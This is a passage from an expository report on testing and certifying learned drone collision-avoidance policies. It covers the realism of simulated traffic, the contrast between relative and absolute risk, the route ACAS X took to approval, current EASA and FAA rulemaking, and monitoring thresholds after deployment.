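Recorded traffic is less realistic than it looks, because the recorded vehicles follow their old paths whatever the vehicle under test does. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *REINS*, measured the effect using recordings of a German motorway. In the basic test, a planner controlled one vehicle and the rest replayed their recorded paths. In the reactive version, vehicles within 50 m switched to a standard car-following model once they began to interact with the test vehicle.

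| Episodes with a collision | Recorded paths | Reacting vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| REINS, which looks up and checks driving rules written by a language model | 6.12% | 6.94% |
| Plan-R1, trained by reinforcement learning | 12.78% | 15.36% |

Collision rates rose by 13% for REINS and 20% for Plan-R1 when other drivers could brake, though braking might be expected to reduce them. This is possibly because a car that brakes or speeds up leaves its recorded path and disturbs the vehicles around it. The reacting vehicles also follow a formula, and human drivers may behave differently from both versions of the simulated traffic.

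Averages over five random seeds don't show how much of the change is due to chance. With independent episodes in each version, reliably detecting the change for REINS would take about 14,000 episodes per version, and detecting the larger change for Plan-R1 would take about 2,800. Using the same starting situations in both versions would reduce these numbers.

For the roof, the tester could run the same schedules in three versions, with visitors that follow recorded paths, use MVP or respond late. If losses vary from 4 to 11 per 100 flight hours across the versions, an interval of 6.8 to 7.2 calculated from only one of them would badly understate the uncertainty. The spread roughly measures how much the result depends on the behaviour model, although the loss rate with real visitors could fall outside it.

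### Rankings and absolute risk

A simulator can put two drones on a collision course and corrupt their GPS thousands of times, which would be irresponsible in a flight test. It can also repeat an encounter exactly, which a flight test can't, so a tester can change one condition or compare two controllers under the same random disturbances.

These comparisons can hold even when the simulator's absolute failure rates are wrong. If the simulator includes only half as many long GPS faults as real operations do, it may understate both controllers' failure rates by a similar factor, which would leave their ranking unchanged. In the motorway study, Plan-R1's collision rate was 2.1 times that of REINS when other vehicles followed recorded paths and 2.2 times when they reacted. In a separate simulated test, Gaussian noise equal to 10% of each input's standard deviation raised the rates to 8.14% for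 REINS and 19.87% for Plan-R1, a ratio of 2.4. Cui and colleagues describe their absolute collision rates as "not deployment grade", partly because they deliberately made the traffic difficult, and they claim only the relative improvement.

The ranking of two controllers can reverse when conditions change, as it did for Callari and colleagues' two methods and Brittain and colleagues' two policies. A ranking is most trustworthy when it holds under several plausible models of noise and traffic and neither controller has learned to exploit the simulator.

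The case against quoting an absolute collision risk is much stronger. That risk is often calculated by multiplying three estimates: the number of encounters per hour, the probability that an encounter leads to a near mid-air collision (NMAC), and the probability that an NMAC becomes a collision. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, the product could be wrong by a factor of eight, and an uncertainty interval based only on the number of simulations would include none of that error.

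A new operator can't practically verify a very low collision rate in service. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, the 2025 review of the field, gives a mid-air collision rate of about one in 4 million flight hours for US general aviation. Showing that drones do at least as well would take about 12 million flight hours without a collision. The target that Chen and colleagues used for air taxis, 0.94 collisions per 100,000 flight hours, also looks doubtful because it is about 38 times the general aviation rate. Air taxis could meet it and still collide far more often than light aircraft do now.

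A defensible report would give the simulated rate, its assumptions, and the rates under alternative models, so that an operator can see which assumption most needs checking. For example, it might list 7 losses per 100 flight hours with drifting GPS errors and cooperative visitors, and 11 when the visitors held their course.

### How ACAS X reached service

The development of ACAS X shows how simulation can support an approval when other evidence backs it up. The designers wrote a probability model of how aircraft move, calculated the best advisory for each situation, and stored the results in a table, rather than training a neural network by trial and error. But they faced the same difficulty of proving a very low failure rate.

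*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* describes tests that simulated traffic using encounter models fitted to nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States. The traffic was therefore based on real flights, unlike traffic from a generator whose settings the designers chose themselves. Over 15 months, the team alternated between running simulations and changing the avoidance logic. They used random simulations to estimate risk and adaptive stress testing to look for likely failures.

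For ACAS Xa, the version intended for airliners, the team then flew 279 scripted encounters in two major flight tests. These could not have established the failure rate. Even if the 279 had been a random sample and all had gone well, the upper limit on that rate would have been about 1.1% per encounter, roughly 700 times the NMAC probability of 1.50 × 10⁻⁵ in the earlier ACAS X simulations. The encounters were also not a random sample, because developmental flight tests have to keep the aircraft safely separated at all times. The team used the data to check and update the simulator, which made the simulated results more credible. The flights also exposed performance problems and let pilots comment on the alerts.

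A nine-month evaluation in ordinary operations across the United States followed. It led to changes in the alerts that warn pilots of nearby traffic and in the software that tracks other aircraft. The problems behind these changes had remained after the simulations and scripted flights, which is a good reason to include a period of limited operation in any test plan for a learned policy.

RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe write technical standards for aviation equipment. Their committees saw the results throughout development, and other organisations evaluated the system independently. Their joint standard for ACAS Xa includes the avoidance logic as computer code, so manufacturers don't have to interpret a description of it. The equivalent for a learned policy would be fixed network weights and the exact processing of its inputs. The FAA and its European counterpart then approve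 the equipment and its installation in each type of aircraft. They also issue procedures for pilots and controllers.

Researchers and regulators continue to monitor collision-avoidance systems after approval. Whenever TCAS or ACAS X issues an advisory to manoeuvre, it broadcasts details of the advisory and the intruder. Researchers and regulators collect these broadcasts and look for patterns. Data on unwanted TCAS alerts helped the ACAS X designers greatly reduce such alerts.

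The service record of these systems is encouraging but hard to interpret. The mid-air collision rate for jet airliners fell nearly a hundredfold between 1970 and 2025, to about one in 650 million flight hours. Radar, transponders and air traffic procedures also improved in those years, so the fall cannot be attributed to TCAS alone. Even a proven system does not prevent every collision. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed a controller's instruction that conflicted with its TCAS advisory, which was not the response the system's designers had assumed.

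The review describes deep reinforcement learning methods for collision avoidance as "often brittle" and in need of careful tuning. According to the review, a collision-avoidance system on a crewed aircraft must check a broadcast position by interrogating the other aircraft's transponder before relying on it. A small drone cannot check its neighbours' GPS reports this way.

### What regulators and standards bodies ask for

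By early December 2026, regulators had published general expectations for learned systems in aviation, but the detailed rules for reinforcement learning were unfinished. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, a 2026 paper, explains that existing software standards are insufficient because they assume engineers derive software from written requirements, whereas a learned system's behaviour comes from data.

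The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest in describing the evidence it wants. In a September paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain", meaning the conditions it is designed for. The evidence should include robustness testing and performance monitoring, cover normal, abnormal and extreme conditions, and link clearly to the aircraft's safety assessment. The paper sets no acceptable failure rate or minimum number of simulations, so the applicant has to choose and justify its own.

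The legal requirements are still proposals. EASA explains that the draft specifications for trustworthy AI it published in November 2025 are intended to support AI use in areas of aviation covered by the EU's AI Act. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to the rules for particular aviation activities. In June, EASA (2026) released separate draft guidance on reinforcement learning and advanced automation, including operations in which no human is present. Consultation on that guidance closed on 12 August.

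EUROCAE and the engineering organisation SAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft systems, known as ED-324 or ARP6983. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. A separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due on 30 June 2027, so designers of a learned separation policy can't assume that the main standard will fully cover their method.

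The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* says that AI must be shown to be safe before it is used in aviation. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US government research report, finds that learned systems for tasks such as collision avoidance need new standards and certification processes. It also examines run-time assurance, in which a separate system monitors the learned one and limits or replaces its commands when necessary.

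For delivery drones, the most important US rule is Part 108, which would allow routine flights beyond the operator's sight. The final version was still under review on 3 December, four days before its legal deadline, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* says that the proposal would replace case-by-case certification with acceptance based on industry standards. Woolpert's *Part 108*, a company's account of the proposal, says that manufacturers would declare that they comply and supply test data on request. It traces the requirements for keeping aircraft apart to standards from ASTM, an industry standards organisation. Autonomy Global's *Developing ASTM Standards to Support FAA's Future Part 108 Rules* says that ASTM plans to complete a set of performance standards and work with the FAA on recognising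 them.

The proposed right-of-way rules affect the traffic model. In some areas, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to drones, but a pilot can only give way to a drone he or she has noticed. According to the FAA, some commenters on the proposal wanted more crewed aircraft to carry broadcasting equipment, while a smaller group preferred to require drones to detect and avoid crewed aircraft. Ryan also reports that the US Government Accountability Office found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft. Until these questions are settled, a test should include crewed aircraft that give way late and others that never do, whatever the rule requires.

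A sweep over noise and traffic can supply part of what these bodies want. The combinations that pass set measurable limits on the operational domain, and the combinations beyond those limits show how quickly safety declines. Paired runs with MVP show what the learned policy contributes. A sweep provides no evidence that the flight software is free of bugs or secure against intrusion, or that an operator would understand an alarm in time to act on it.

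### Monitoring against the tested range

Once drones are flying, the operator has to check that conditions still resemble those in the simulation sweep. In the hypothetical rooftop sweep, with 30 m sensor errors, the policy met its safety limit at one arrival a minute but not at three, so the operator has to check noise and traffic together.

| Live conditions at the roof (invented) | Response |
|---|---|
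| Errors up to 15 m, up to three arrivals a minute | Normal operation |
| Errors of 15–30 m | Limit arrivals to one a minute |
| Errors above 30 m, or GPS disagrees with an independent position source | Stop departures; send airborne drones to separate holding areas and land them one at a time |
| Arrivals from an untested direction | Stop departures on that route until simulations cover it |

The error is hard to measure because a receiver's own accuracy estimate can look good during a fault, and neighbouring drones may all report positions with the same error. The operator needs an independent measurement, such as one from a camera that recognises landmarks or from rooftop radio equipment that measures distance. The observation filter tested under GNSS degradation depended on an assumed maximum error, and an independent measurement could show when real errors exceed it.

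Traffic is easier to measure, but random variation can trigger false alarms. Suppose the tested limit is an average of three arrivals a minute and the monitor counts arrivals in ten-minute periods, so the expected count at the limit is 30. If traffic stayed at the limit and arrivals were random and independent, an alarm set to trigger at 45 or more would go off falsely in about 0.6% of periods, or roughly once every three ten-hour days. If the average rose to five a minute, the alarm would detect the increase in the first full period about 78% of the time. A lower threshold would detect increases sooner but interrupt more deliveries.

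The response to an alarm also needs testing. Switching to MVP may not help when the GPS is wrong, because MVP uses the same reports. Ten drones that all change controller or head for holding areas at once could conflict with one another. The simulator should include the switch, with the sensor fault still present, and the return to normal operation. Requiring several minutes of good conditions before the return would stop the system from switching back and forth.

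EASA also asks how an operator will detect worsening performance and changes in the data after deployment. Waiting for collisions or NMACs would take far too long, but ordinary passes can reveal a bad simulator quickly. Suppose the simulator predicts that 5% of reported passing distances will be below 70 m. In 1,000 independent passes, the operator should expect about 50 such distances, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the operator counts 90, something in the simulator is almost certainly wrong. The prediction and the count must both use reported distances, which include sensor noise. A count near 50 would support the simulator's model of ordinary traffic, but an NMAC may depend on rare faults that did not occur in any of those passes.
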